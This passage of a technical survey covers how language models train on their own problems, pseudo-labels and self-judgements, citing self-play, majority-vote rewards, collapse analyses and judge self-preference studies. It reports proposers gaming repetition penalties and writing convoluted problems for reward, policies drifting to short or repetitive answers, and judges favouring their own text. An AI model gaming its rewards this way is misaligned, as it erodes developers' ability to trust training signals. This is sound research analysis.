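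Old agents are useful here as opponents, and the rules of the game still decide who won. Training a new agent to imitate an average of the old ones would preserve their mistakes. AlphaZero did not use a league of old agents, probably because in chess and Go a player who beats a stronger opponent usually beats the weaker ones too. This makes cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, less likely.

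### Models that set their own problems

Language models can do self-play by setting and solving problems instead of making moves. In Absolute Zero, a single model acts as both *proposer* and *solver*. The proposer writes a short program and an input for it. Python runs the program, and the system rejects it if it fails, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs on two runs. If the program is accepted, the system makes a problem by hiding the program, the input or the output. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Python then checks the answer.

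The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, with penalties for wrong answers and bad formatting. For a valid problem, the proposer gets

0 if the solver always or never succeeds, and 1 − success rate otherwise.

A problem solved in two of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75. Zhao and colleagues began with a trivial program that returns its input, and used no human-written problems. During training, a 7-billion-parameter coding model rose from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests. Its combined average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Larger models gained more. The "zero" refers only to the absence of human-written problems, since the model had already learned from human text in pretraining and Python supplied the correct outputs.

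R-Zero removes Python as well. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposer that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers each one several times. If s is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the proposer's reward is min(s, 1 − s), which is highest when half the attempts agree, minus a penalty for repetition within a batch. The solver then trains on its own most common answers as pseudo-labels, so the model supplies both the questions and the answers used to grade it.

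Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated the check on problems from the check on answers. Their 4-billion-parameter model acted as both proposer, writing programs, and solver, predicting their outputs. In some runs, a *gate* admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. The rewards came either from the true output or from the model itself. In the second case, the solver's reward depended on agreement between its attempts, and the proposer's reward depended on the claimed output. The researchers repeated the experiment in a toy language whose valid programs always have exactly one output.

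| Gate on problems | Source of rewards | Python accuracy (14% at start) | Toy language accuracy (53% at start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | The model | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | The model | 0.7% | 18% |

With the gate on, the model learned even when it approved its own answers, but the gate is an outside check because it runs the code. Without the gate, the Python runs filled with programs whose output depended on chance or display details, and even true outputs became useless as a training signal. In the toy language, which has no such ambiguity, true outputs kept the model near its starting level, while self-approval still made it much worse. The runs lasted at most 700 steps, so they do not rule out a slower failure under self-approval.

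The gate also had to be strict. The researchers let a random share of failing programs through while the model supplied its own rewards. At a 5% leak, test accuracy hardly changed, but in training the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 65% at a 20% leak but only 0.4% at a 40% leak. Even then, an average over several kinds of task stayed close to its starting level, so that average alone would not have revealed the failure. Pu and colleagues contrast this with another 2026 result, in which training on a fixed set of problems tolerated a verifier with up to 15% errors. In self-play, bad problems also influence which problems the proposer writes next.

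### When the problems run out

A strict gate keeps bad problems out but cannot supply new ones. In Pu and colleagues' run with true outputs and the gate on, the model learned quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly from stored problems until about step 440, and then stopped improving. In the self-rewarded run with a strict gate, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs late in the run entered the training pool, and loosening the gate did not help.

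R-Zero's gains end sooner. In tests by Li and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score rose from 42.6% to 49.1% over three rounds, then fell back to 42.9% by the fifth. Each round trained the solver for only 15 steps. The share of questions that a judge model classed as equivalent to earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%, even as the penalty for repetition fell. That penalty compared wording only within a batch, so the proposer could avoid it by reusing a question from an earlier batch or by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels.

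Li and colleagues penalized the proposer for writing questions that resembled any past question. To compare questions, they translated them into code that captures how each is solved. They also drew 30% of the solver's training data from earlier rounds. The model then improved in all five rounds, reaching 52.6%, compared with 51.2% without the old questions in the solver's data. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also found that the variety of R-Zero's questions stagnates early and that standard measures of wording don't detect this. Randomly withholding part of the proposer's vocabulary raised an 8-billion-parameter solver's average score by 4.4 points.

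Self-play can also produce new problems that are of little use for training. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for 200 rounds on 3,323 theorems from an outside dataset, with Lean checking every proof. For each unsolved theorem, a proposer wrote an easier, related one. When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, it eventually wrote long, convoluted statements. Over 80% of them joined several claims with "or", compared with under 10% of the target theorems. The solver proved many of these statements, but they did little to help it prove the targets.

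To prevent this, the researchers added a frozen copy of the original model that scored each problem for relevance and clarity. After reading many generated problems, they wrote its instructions to mark down the flaws they had seen. The projected long-run share of solved theorems rose from 65.5% to 67.1%, a small gain given that the projections vary by about 1.1 points. Although a model approved the problems, Lean still checked the proofs, so an inaccurate score could waste effort but not teach the solver a false proof.

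The outside theorems mattered more. When the proposer was not given them and had no relevance score, self-play did no better on them than ordinary reinforcement learning, even though it produced plenty of hard problems. A proposer that was given them but never trained did better, until the solver had mastered the kinds of problem that proposer wrote. With one training method, the solver's attempts also became so alike that it solved each problem either every time or never, which left the proposer without any reward.

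Outside material can enter self-play in other ways. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer when training on its problem would move the solver in the same direction as training on a fixed outside set. SPICE is one of several methods that ground problems in real data. Its proposer writes questions from documents that the solver cannot see. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies self-play to agents that search for information, and reports that they match or exceed strong agents trained on prepared questions and answers.

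Self-play is harder in subjects without an outside check. According to *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a proposer in an open-ended field tends to generate tidy, familiar tasks and omit rarer ones such as subtle metaphors or logical paradoxes. The system also lacks a reliable success rate in such fields, so the proposer has no reliable way to measure how hard a task is for the solver.

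## Labels and rewards a model makes from its own answers

In subjects without an outside check, a developer can train a model on pseudo-labels, which are the model's own answers treated as correct. This often raises test scores nearly as much as training on true labels does, at least for a while, even though by the argument about the prize and the frog it should teach the model nothing new about the world.

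### From pseudo-labels to majority votes

Training a model on its own labels is older than language models. For example, a classifier can learn from a few labelled photographs, label a much larger collection, and then train on those labels. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al.) traces today's methods back to this work on classifiers, including Dong-Hyun Lee's pseudo-labels of 2013 and a 2004 proposal by Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio to favour confident predictions. The classifier methods assume that examples of each class cluster together, with few examples between the clusters. If so, making the classifier more confident on unlabelled examples moves the boundary between classes into the gaps, where it probably belongs.

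Pseudo-labelling is prone to *confirmation bias*, which Eric Arazo and colleagues studied in 2020. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 60% chance of showing a wolf and a 40% chance of showing a dog. The pseudo-label is always the likelier class, so the push on the classifier's log-odds is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 towards "wolf", whatever the animal is. If it is a dog, the classifier becomes more confident in its mistake and repeats it in the next round. If the classifier instead drew the label at random from its own probabilities, the average push would be zero.

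For language models, the usual version is a *majority-vote reward*. The best-known method is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), from 2025, which trains a model on the questions it is about to be tested on, without their answers. The model attempts each question N times, and

reward for an attempt = 1 if its final answer is the most frequent of the N, and 0 otherwise.

Marking the four answers to 47 + 38 by majority vote gives the same marks as the self-marking model gave, because most of the answers are 75. If most had been 85, the marks would have matched the calculator's.

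*Confidence rewards* need no vote. For an answer of T tokens, let p_t be the model's probabilities for the next token at position t, and let p_t(y_t) be the probability of the token it wrote. Common choices are

probability: p_1(y_1) × p_2(y_2) × … × p_T(y_T)

average log-probability: (1/T) Σ log p_t(y_t)

negative entropy: −(1/T) Σ H(p_t)

self-certainty: (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ p_t),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. All four tend to favour answers in which the model had little doubt about the next token.

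*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) collects published comparisons between training on the majority vote among a model's own answers and training on true answers. Training on majority votes raised Qwen2.5-3B's average on two mathematics tests from 60.9% to 72.8%, compared with 73.1% for true answers. It raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on one test from 52% to 71%, compared with 86.5% for true answers. Across eight such comparisons, majority votes recovered between 55% and 111% of the gain from true answers. The two figures above 100% are for TTRL, which had the advantage of training on the test questions.

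### Why agreement reinforces itself

He and colleagues worked out what a majority-vote reward does to a single question. The update maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the model at the start of the round. If that model gives answer y the probability p(y) and the updated one gives it q(y), the quantity to maximise is

Σ q(y) [r(y) − β log (q(y)/p(y))].

At the maximum, r(y) − β log (q(y)/p(y)) is the same for every answer, so q(y) is proportional to p(y) e^(r(y)/β). Answers that match the majority have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. If the majority answer has a share p, one full update therefore gives

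p_new = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct, just as a filter multiplies the odds of a quirk by s. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35% of the time. At β = 1, the factor is about 2.7, and over three rounds the wrong answer's share rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, while the right answer's share falls to 4%. He and colleagues call this process *sharpening*.

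Each real training step moves the model only part of the way towards this optimum. The researchers trained on four problems separately, with 1,024 attempts per step so that chance would hardly affect the vote. The leading answers started with 7% to 15% of the vote. After 50 steps, the same answers had at least 98%.

The growth in the wrong answer's share depends on renewing the reference model each round. With a fixed reference and β = 1, the optimal share would stay at 0.64 however long training went on. But a fixed reference limits the share only if the penalty is large enough. He et al. tried β = 0.005, which makes the factor e^200, so the optimal share is practically 1 even with a fixed reference. That may be why this penalty delayed the model's decline by only about 40 steps.

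### Early gains and later collapse

For their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. At first, training on majority votes did as well as training on true answers, and sometimes better, when tested on three sets of competition problems. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of attempts for each of five rewards, and performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. The most stable run lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. Making more attempts per problem gives a more reliable vote, but it made the model collapse sooner. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts, but remained stable through the first pass with eight.

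The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding an answer's probability produced overly short answers, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewarding average log-probability or negative entropy doesn't favor short answers, but it led to repetition of predictable text, which raises both measures. Majority votes and self-certainty declined most slowly.

To see what happens to individual answers, the team also trained on one problem at a time, for 25 problems, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 of the runs, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In another test, the team trained separately on each of six problems for which the most confident attempt was usually wrong. The model became more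 confident in those errors, yet its answers to two problems outside the training data changed from wrong to right.

Models that trained on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse within 600 steps, while those that trained on 512 or more did. Training on 32 problems improved scores on other tests even when the problems were chosen so that the majority answer was wrong on nearly all of them. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorises a few isolated answers without changing much else. After 600 steps, the model's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This makes TTRL relatively safe, because the test it trains on usually has few questions.

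The time to collapse also varies between models. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps, and those that lasted longer tended to gain more from training on true answers. He et al. therefore propose the time to collapse as a test, one that takes little compute, of how well a model will respond to reinforcement learning.

Similar failures appear outside mathematics. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems per subject. Majority votes produced lasting gains only for a Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining. For Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, the gains were temporary, and training collapsed after about 500 steps as the model converged on a single output. Self-certainty rewards led to collapse in every setting.

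Sharpening alone does not explain these collapses. Applied to each question separately, the formula predicts that the model will eventually always give the answer that was most common at the start. Its accuracy would then match the starting accuracy of the majority vote, which is usually higher than that of a single attempt. But He and colleagues define collapse as fewer than 1% of the rewards agreeing with the true ones. At that point, the model is giving wrong answers almost unanimously, even to questions it used to get right, so errors must be spreading from one question to another.

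### When wrong votes cancel

Labeling errors can spread because every question changes the same weights. Wilson and colleagues use the same fact to explain why majority votes work so well early on. A training step in their main experiment adds up the gradients from 256 questions and applies the sum to the whole model. They found that in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so a wrong label has little effect on its own question. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 of the questions they examined, but the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of those 76.

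What matters is whether the errors from different questions add up. A hundred steps in random directions take a walker about ten steps from the start, while a hundred steps in one direction take her a hundred. To apply this to training, Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the true-label update and a part at right angles to it. Let R be the length of the part at right angles divided by the length of the true-label update. Then

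R² = ε × (s_e²/s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1) ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1) ρ_g].

Here B is the number of questions in the batch, ε is the share with a wrong majority, s_e is the typical size of one question's error, and s_g is the typical size of its true-label gradient. The *error coherence* ρ_e is the average alignment between the errors of two questions, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they point the same way, and ρ_g is the same measure for true-label gradients. As the batch grows, unrelated errors shrink relative to the useful signal, however many labels are wrong, while errors with a common direction grow as fast as the signal.

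Suppose 40% of the majority answers are wrong, errors and true-label gradients are the same size, and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, they turn the update 14 degrees away from the true-label direction with a batch of 256 questions, and only 5 degrees with a batch of 2,560. If the error coherence, ρ_e, is also 0.02, the angles are 24 and 22 degrees, so the larger batch hardly helps. These angles assume that the wrong votes don't also shrink the update's component along the true-label direction. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the researchers measured a ρ_g between 0.007 and 0.022 and a ρ_e below 0.0005, about the same as for a random reward.

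They then compared the two updates directly on five models. Even two true-label updates differ if they come from different questions, so the researchers split the questions in half and compared updates across the halves. The table gives the cosine of the angle between updates, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The last column corrects for noise from sampling questions, but sampling error can still make its values slightly greater than 1.

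| Model | True labels against true labels | Majority votes against true labels | Majority votes against true labels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

On average, majority votes move all five models in the same direction as true labels. The comparison leaves out questions that the model always or never solved, because true labels give no gradient on them. Votes still give a gradient on these questions, and when the model never solves a question, they can only reward a wrong answer. Including these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base raised R from 0.43 to 0.75, although the corrected cosine stayed at 0.985.

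The clearest evidence for the role of coherence comes from deliberately corrupted labels. Suppose each true mark r, either 0 or 1, flips with probability ε. Its average value becomes

(1 − ε) r + ε (1 − r) = (1 − 2ε) r + ε.

The ε at the end disappears when training subtracts the group's average. Random flips therefore multiply the average update by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction, so at ε = 30% it keeps 40% of its length. Wilson and colleagues compared these random flips with flips that followed a shared rule, which reversed the marks of the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones.

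| Share of marks flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

When the shared rule flips 30% of the marks, the update points slightly away from the true-label direction. Rewards that favour one kind of answer on every question have the same weakness. On the same model, self-certainty scored 0.902 and a reward for length scored −0.415.

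Rahman and colleagues tested a more natural kind of error by replacing some true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% replaced, most models did about as well as with clean data. Qwen models held up in mathematics and science even at 70%. Llama models in those subjects, and a Qwen model on graph problems, did worse once 50% of the answers were replaced. The cancellation therefore depends on the model and the subject.

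### Where true labels still win

Wilson and colleagues' training runs lasted only 26 steps, while the collapses in the main experiments came after hundreds. Both sets of results are therefore consistent with one sequence. At first, a model's mistakes differ from question to question, so their effects on the weights cancel, while the effects of sound methods shared by many questions add up. Later, the errors probably become similar across questions. The easiest way to make all attempts agree on every question is to give an answer that doesn't depend on the question, as Qwen2.5-3B eventually did in science. Doing so pushes the weights in the same direction on every question, so a larger batch cannot cancel the effect.

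Even the short runs show a hint of this. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors of different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for true-label updates. A small common part like this could build up over hundreds of steps.

The exception for small datasets fits Wilson and colleagues' explanation less well. They expect errors to accumulate when training keeps returning to the same questions, but a run on 32 problems does this and does not fail. One likely reason is that once all eight attempts at a problem agree, every advantage is zero and the problem no longer changes the model. A run on 32 problems soon reaches that point, but with 17,000 problems, attempts at some of them nearly always still disagree, so training keeps changing the model.

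True labels already work better than majority votes within the first 20 training steps, but most of the difference doesn't show in the average score. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, majority votes raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on single attempts by 23.7 percentage points, and true labels raised it by 26.2. Votes raised the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 attempts only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while true labels raised it to 84.5%. Much of the gain from votes comes from the model more reliably giving the answers it already reached most often.

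These labels and rewards do teach the model something more. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest test problems. After 20 steps of training on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66 (20%), while chance variation between samples would change about 7%. Of the 68 problems it had been right on before training, it became wrong on only 3.

Adding some true labels should help most against errors that share a direction. For very large batches, the formula gives

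R = ε × (s_e/s_g) × √(ρ_e/ρ_g).

If a random half of the questions had true labels, ε and R would both halve. If a batch contained only votes, giving every vote less weight would make the update smaller without changing its direction.

### Changing how much each vote counts

A *confidence filter* drops questions on which the model's attempts disagree too much. If training requires at least half of the attempts to agree, the wrong answer with a 40% share never becomes a label. But three of the four answers to 47 + 38 were 75, so the filter would accept that wrong answer as a label. Using confidence to choose the winning answer can also make the training signal less accurate. When Wilson and colleagues picked the answer with the highest total self-certainty instead of the most frequent one, the share of wrong marks rose from 7.5% to 23.3%, and the corrected cosine fell from 0.997 to 0.975.

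Co-Reward, a method that He and colleagues describe, favors answers that stay the same when a question is reworded. The model answers both the original question and a paraphrase. An attempt earns one point if it matches the majority answer to the original and another if it matches the majority answer to the paraphrase. This can expose a mistake that depends on the phrasing, but not one that the model makes under every phrasing, such as forgetting to carry when adding.

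A *slowly updated teacher* supplies labels from an average of the model's recent versions. Its weights might move 1% of the way towards the current model's at each step, so after 100 steps only about 63% of a sudden change in the model has reached the teacher. This slows the feedback, but a teacher whose majority answer starts out wrong will still pass that answer on. Labels can also become too old. Wilson and colleagues labelled a model's answers at step 20 with the votes of the original model. The old votes were right on 33% of questions and current votes on 35%, but the old votes delivered only 63% of the true-label update, compared with 98% for current votes.

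Yang and colleagues conclude that such safeguards reduce confirmation bias but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers. These safeguards can still be effective. RESTRAIN, which adds penalties to self-training, raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on six tests from 38.0% to 51.0%, compared with 51.4% when trained on true labels. For another model, it achieved 81% of the gain from true labels.

Votes weighted by tool checks bring in outside evidence. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, had a second language model turn each attempt into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the attempt's answer, the attempt counts as verified. The score of an answer is then

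unverified attempts + ω × verified attempts,

and the answer with the highest score becomes the label. With ω = 5, a single verified 85 beats three unverified 75s by five votes to three. At ω = 1 this is ordinary voting, and a very large ω amounts to ignoring unverified attempts.

The weighted vote beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three mathematics tests. Averaged over the three tests, each model gained between 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% with the weighted vote and 15.8% with TTRL. That test has 30 problems, so five points is one and a half problems. With the checks, the same model still reached 20.0% using 16 attempts per problem instead of 64, and its training used 60% fewer tokens than TTRL.

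Part of this gain came without running any code, since the AIME score was 18.3% when the second model judged attempts just by reading them. When the model being trained wrote the checking programs for its own attempts, the score was 16.7%, only 0.9 points above TTRL, though two other models kept most of their improvement in this setup. Results got worse when the model could use Python while answering and a plain vote followed. Liao and colleagues think this is because faulty tool calls mix with faulty reasoning and the vote rewards both.

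Moderate weights worked best, with values of ω from 2 to 10 performing about equally well for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Counting only verified attempts was less reliable because the small checking model correctly judged only 73% of that model's attempts, so strict filtering discarded many good answers. An even weaker checker made the labels less stable than they were under ordinary voting.

Liao and colleagues also tried logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The second model translated each solution into logical constraints, which a program called Z3 checked. Ordinary majority votes lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. Votes weighted by Z3's results raised it to 78.5%.

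## Models that judge their own outputs

Calculators and solvers can't check most writing. A program can't decide which of two condolence letters is kinder, and a majority vote doesn't work because no two letters are alike enough to count as the same answer. Developers therefore have a language model compare the answers, and sometimes that model also wrote them.

### From written principles to a reward

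RLAIF became widely known through Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022). People first write a list of principles, for example that the assistant should choose the less harmful response. The model in training, usually called the *policy*, writes two responses to a prompt. A judge model reads the prompt, both responses and one of the principles, and gives a probability p that the first response is better. From many such comparisons, a reward model learns to score responses by minimising

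−p log σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − p) log σ(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are its scores for the two responses, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a gap in scores into a probability. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to score highly with the reward model. Anthropic used AI judgements only for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Meta researchers, 2024) uses the same model to generate responses and judge them, so each round of DPO changes how the model judges as well as how it responds.

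Some newer systems skip the reward model and use the judge's scores directly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, trains a model to predict what a computer environment, such as a Linux terminal, will return after a command. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and these ratings make up most of the reward. *ConsistRM* (2026), by Liang, Liu and colleagues at Baidu, trains generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before choosing one.

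There are strong practical reasons to use AI judges. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), two models scored 2,000 answers for $77.81. The researchers estimate that using three human annotators per answer would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. A written principle is also easier to inspect and change than a standard implicit in thousands of human votes. And judging is often easier than writing, since a reader can notice that a summary omits the main point without being able to write a better one.

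Whether AI judges are more consistent than people, as they are supposed to be, depends on the judge. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that three commercial models changed their verdicts on more than 45% of answer pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped.

### Telling bias from a better answer

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs by others. A judge that often chooses its own outputs does not necessarily show self-preference. A strong model may prefer its own answers to a weak model's 90% of the time because its answers are better 90% of the time.

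Chen and colleagues therefore compared each judge with a panel of three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their measure is

share of pairs in which the judge prefers its own answer − share in which the panel prefers it.

On 500 general questions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to a Llama model's 52.3% of the time, while the panel preferred them 54.5% of the time. By this measure, Qwen slightly underrated itself. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, overrated itself by 41.7 percentage points, and the 14-billion-parameter version by 2.1. The panel is an imperfect standard, as it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on a sample of 100 pairs.

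Random judging can explain the smallest model's result without any bias. Suppose the panel prefers a weak model's answers only 8% of the time. If that model judged at random, it would choose its own answers half the time, and its measured self-preference would be 42 points.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than its opponent's, then replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the opponent's. The self-preference is the difference

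P(judge votes for its own inferior answer) − P(judge votes for another model's inferior answer).

A judge that picks at random scores zero. The researchers reran four earlier studies with this control, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The Qwen2.5 models had the following results on AlpacaEval, a set of general questions.

| Qwen2.5-Instruct judge | Probability of voting for its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers |
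|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model's verdicts were close to random. Larger judges made fewer mistakes in their own favour, but authorship accounted for a larger share of the remaining mistakes, over half for the largest judge. So a developer who moves to a larger judge may get more accurate verdicts but also a more consistent bias. The control also qualifies the argument that judging is easier than writing, because judges are often unsure about the questions they failed to answer well.

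Yang, Hu and colleagues tested 20 more recent models. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers to 100 questions on a scale of 0 to 10, and treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answer with an equal one from another model, in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they counted how often it chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

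The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, twice the margin for calling two answers equal, so some "equal" pairs were probably unequal. The baseline also corrects for judges that are swayed by order, but not for a judge that scores long answers higher and also writes long answers. Even so, self-preference is clearly not universal among language models, so a developer has to measure it for the particular judge.

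### Where the preference comes from

Style is one likely cause of self-preference. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both competing answers in the same style, Llama-3.1-8B's excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Fine-tuning a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations also reduced this excess, from 10.5 to 2.1 points for Llama and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen. But both changes may also have made the answers more equal in quality, which alone would shrink the apparent bias of an unsure judge.

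Judges may also prefer their own text because they recognise it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) asked judges, in a separate conversation, which of two answers they had written. Among cases of harmful self-preference, recognition and preference had a correlation of 0.63. This is a strong correlation, but recognition need not cause the preference. A judge that wrongly takes B to be the correct answer will prefer the response that chose B, and for the same reason may label that response as its own.

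The right remedy depends on the cause of the bias. A judge can still favor a familiar style after the author's name is removed, and even rewriting the text in another style won't correct a mistaken belief that the judge and writer share.

### How a judge's bias reaches the policy

In ordinary reinforcement learning, all the candidates come from the policy, so a judge's self-preference has no effect on training if it adds the same bonus to each one. If the bonus is one point, two answers that deserve 6 and 8 get 7 and 9, and the gap between them is unchanged. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the extra point.

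The bonus becomes a problem when it varies between candidates. If the judge gives higher scores to certain phrases, the candidates that use them most get the largest bonus. The bonus also matters when answers from several models compete for a place in the training data.

Suppose a judge chooses the answer in one particular style 60% of the time when two answers are equally good. A reward model trained on these choices scores that style higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. More comparisons make the estimate of this gap more precise but don't shrink it, because they all contain the same bias. At its optimum, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of the style by e^(0.41/β). With β = 0.1, the factor is about 58, so a style that began in 2% of answers ends up in 54%. A bias that recurs on every prompt is the extreme case of error coherence, and the reward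 that favoured goblins worked in the same way.

Reward models pick up such biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated superficial features of answers and compared preference models' judgments with people's. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, and the paper traced the biases to the models' training data.

A judge can also favour text written by another model that learned from it. Dawei Li and colleagues named this *preference leakage* in 2025. Suppose a developer uses model M to write fine-tuning examples for a new model, then uses M to judge the new model's answers. The new model has learned some of M's tendencies, so M may rate its answers too highly. A record of authorship would not reveal the problem, because it would list the answers as the new model's own. The same can happen when the judge and the model it judges share an ancestor or belong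 to the same family.

It is easy to miss that a reference judge is related to a model being tested. Chen and colleagues chose their panel to avoid this, and Yang, Hu and colleagues aimed to exclude their reference judges' families. Yet both studies tested Gemma models with a Gemini model among the reference judges, and Google develops both model families.

### Several rounds of self-judged training

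Few experiments follow self-judged training over several rounds and measure the results with outside raters. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, GPT-4 preferred the first trained model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's about 10% of the time, and the third's about 20% of the time. The model's judgements also came to agree slightly more with human ones. Over the same rounds, its answers more than doubled in length. Judge models often favour longer answers, so length may explain part of the rise in GPT-4's preference.

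Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, ran five rounds with four small coding models. In each round a model wrote programs, a review rule selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection. The only difference between runs was the review rule:

- no review;
- an outside check, which required either that the code compile or that it be long enough and not too repetitive;
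- self-review, in which the model kept the quarter of its programs that it found most probable, or the quarter with the highest value of log P("good") − log P("bad").

The table shows each model's accuracy on HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, with the outside check and with the form of self-review that gave that model the highest final accuracy.

| Model | Start | No review | Outside check | Self-review |
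|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every run ended far below its starting score, and self-review ended with a higher score than the outside checks for three of the four models. The differences are small, since 2.5 points on this test is four problems. On a second benchmark, MBPP+, the ranking changed, and StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no review.

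Song and colleagues' results do not directly support their conclusion that stable training needs outside verification. Their outside checks were weak, because code can compile and still do the wrong thing, and no rule tested whether a program solved its task. Adding 5% fresh, verified code did not help either. With it, the model kept 18% of its initial score, compared with 25% without it.

Without any review, most of SantaCoder's and StarCoder2's decline on HumanEval+ also came in the first round. A bias that builds up over rounds would not have had time to develop, so the fine-tuning procedure itself probably caused much of the decline.

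The researchers describe the "good" or "bad" gate as turning into a rubber stamp, with approval scores rising while correctness fell. But the gate always kept the top quarter, so higher scores did not let more code through, and a uniform rise would not change which code was selected. The quality of the code it admitted is better evidence of failure. By the fifth round with the Qwen model, 32.0% of the code that self-review accepted passed an execution check, about the same as the 33.4% in the run without review. The compile check brought this to 89.8%.

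The paper's theorem covers the case in which a judge gives every output the model is likely to produce the same score. Selection then has no effect, and the process becomes training on unfiltered outputs. A second result bounds the harm from a less extreme judge. Let ε be the largest gap between the judge's and an outside standard's chance of accepting any output, and let z be the smallest share of outputs that the standard accepts on any prompt. The total difference between the two resulting training distributions is then at most

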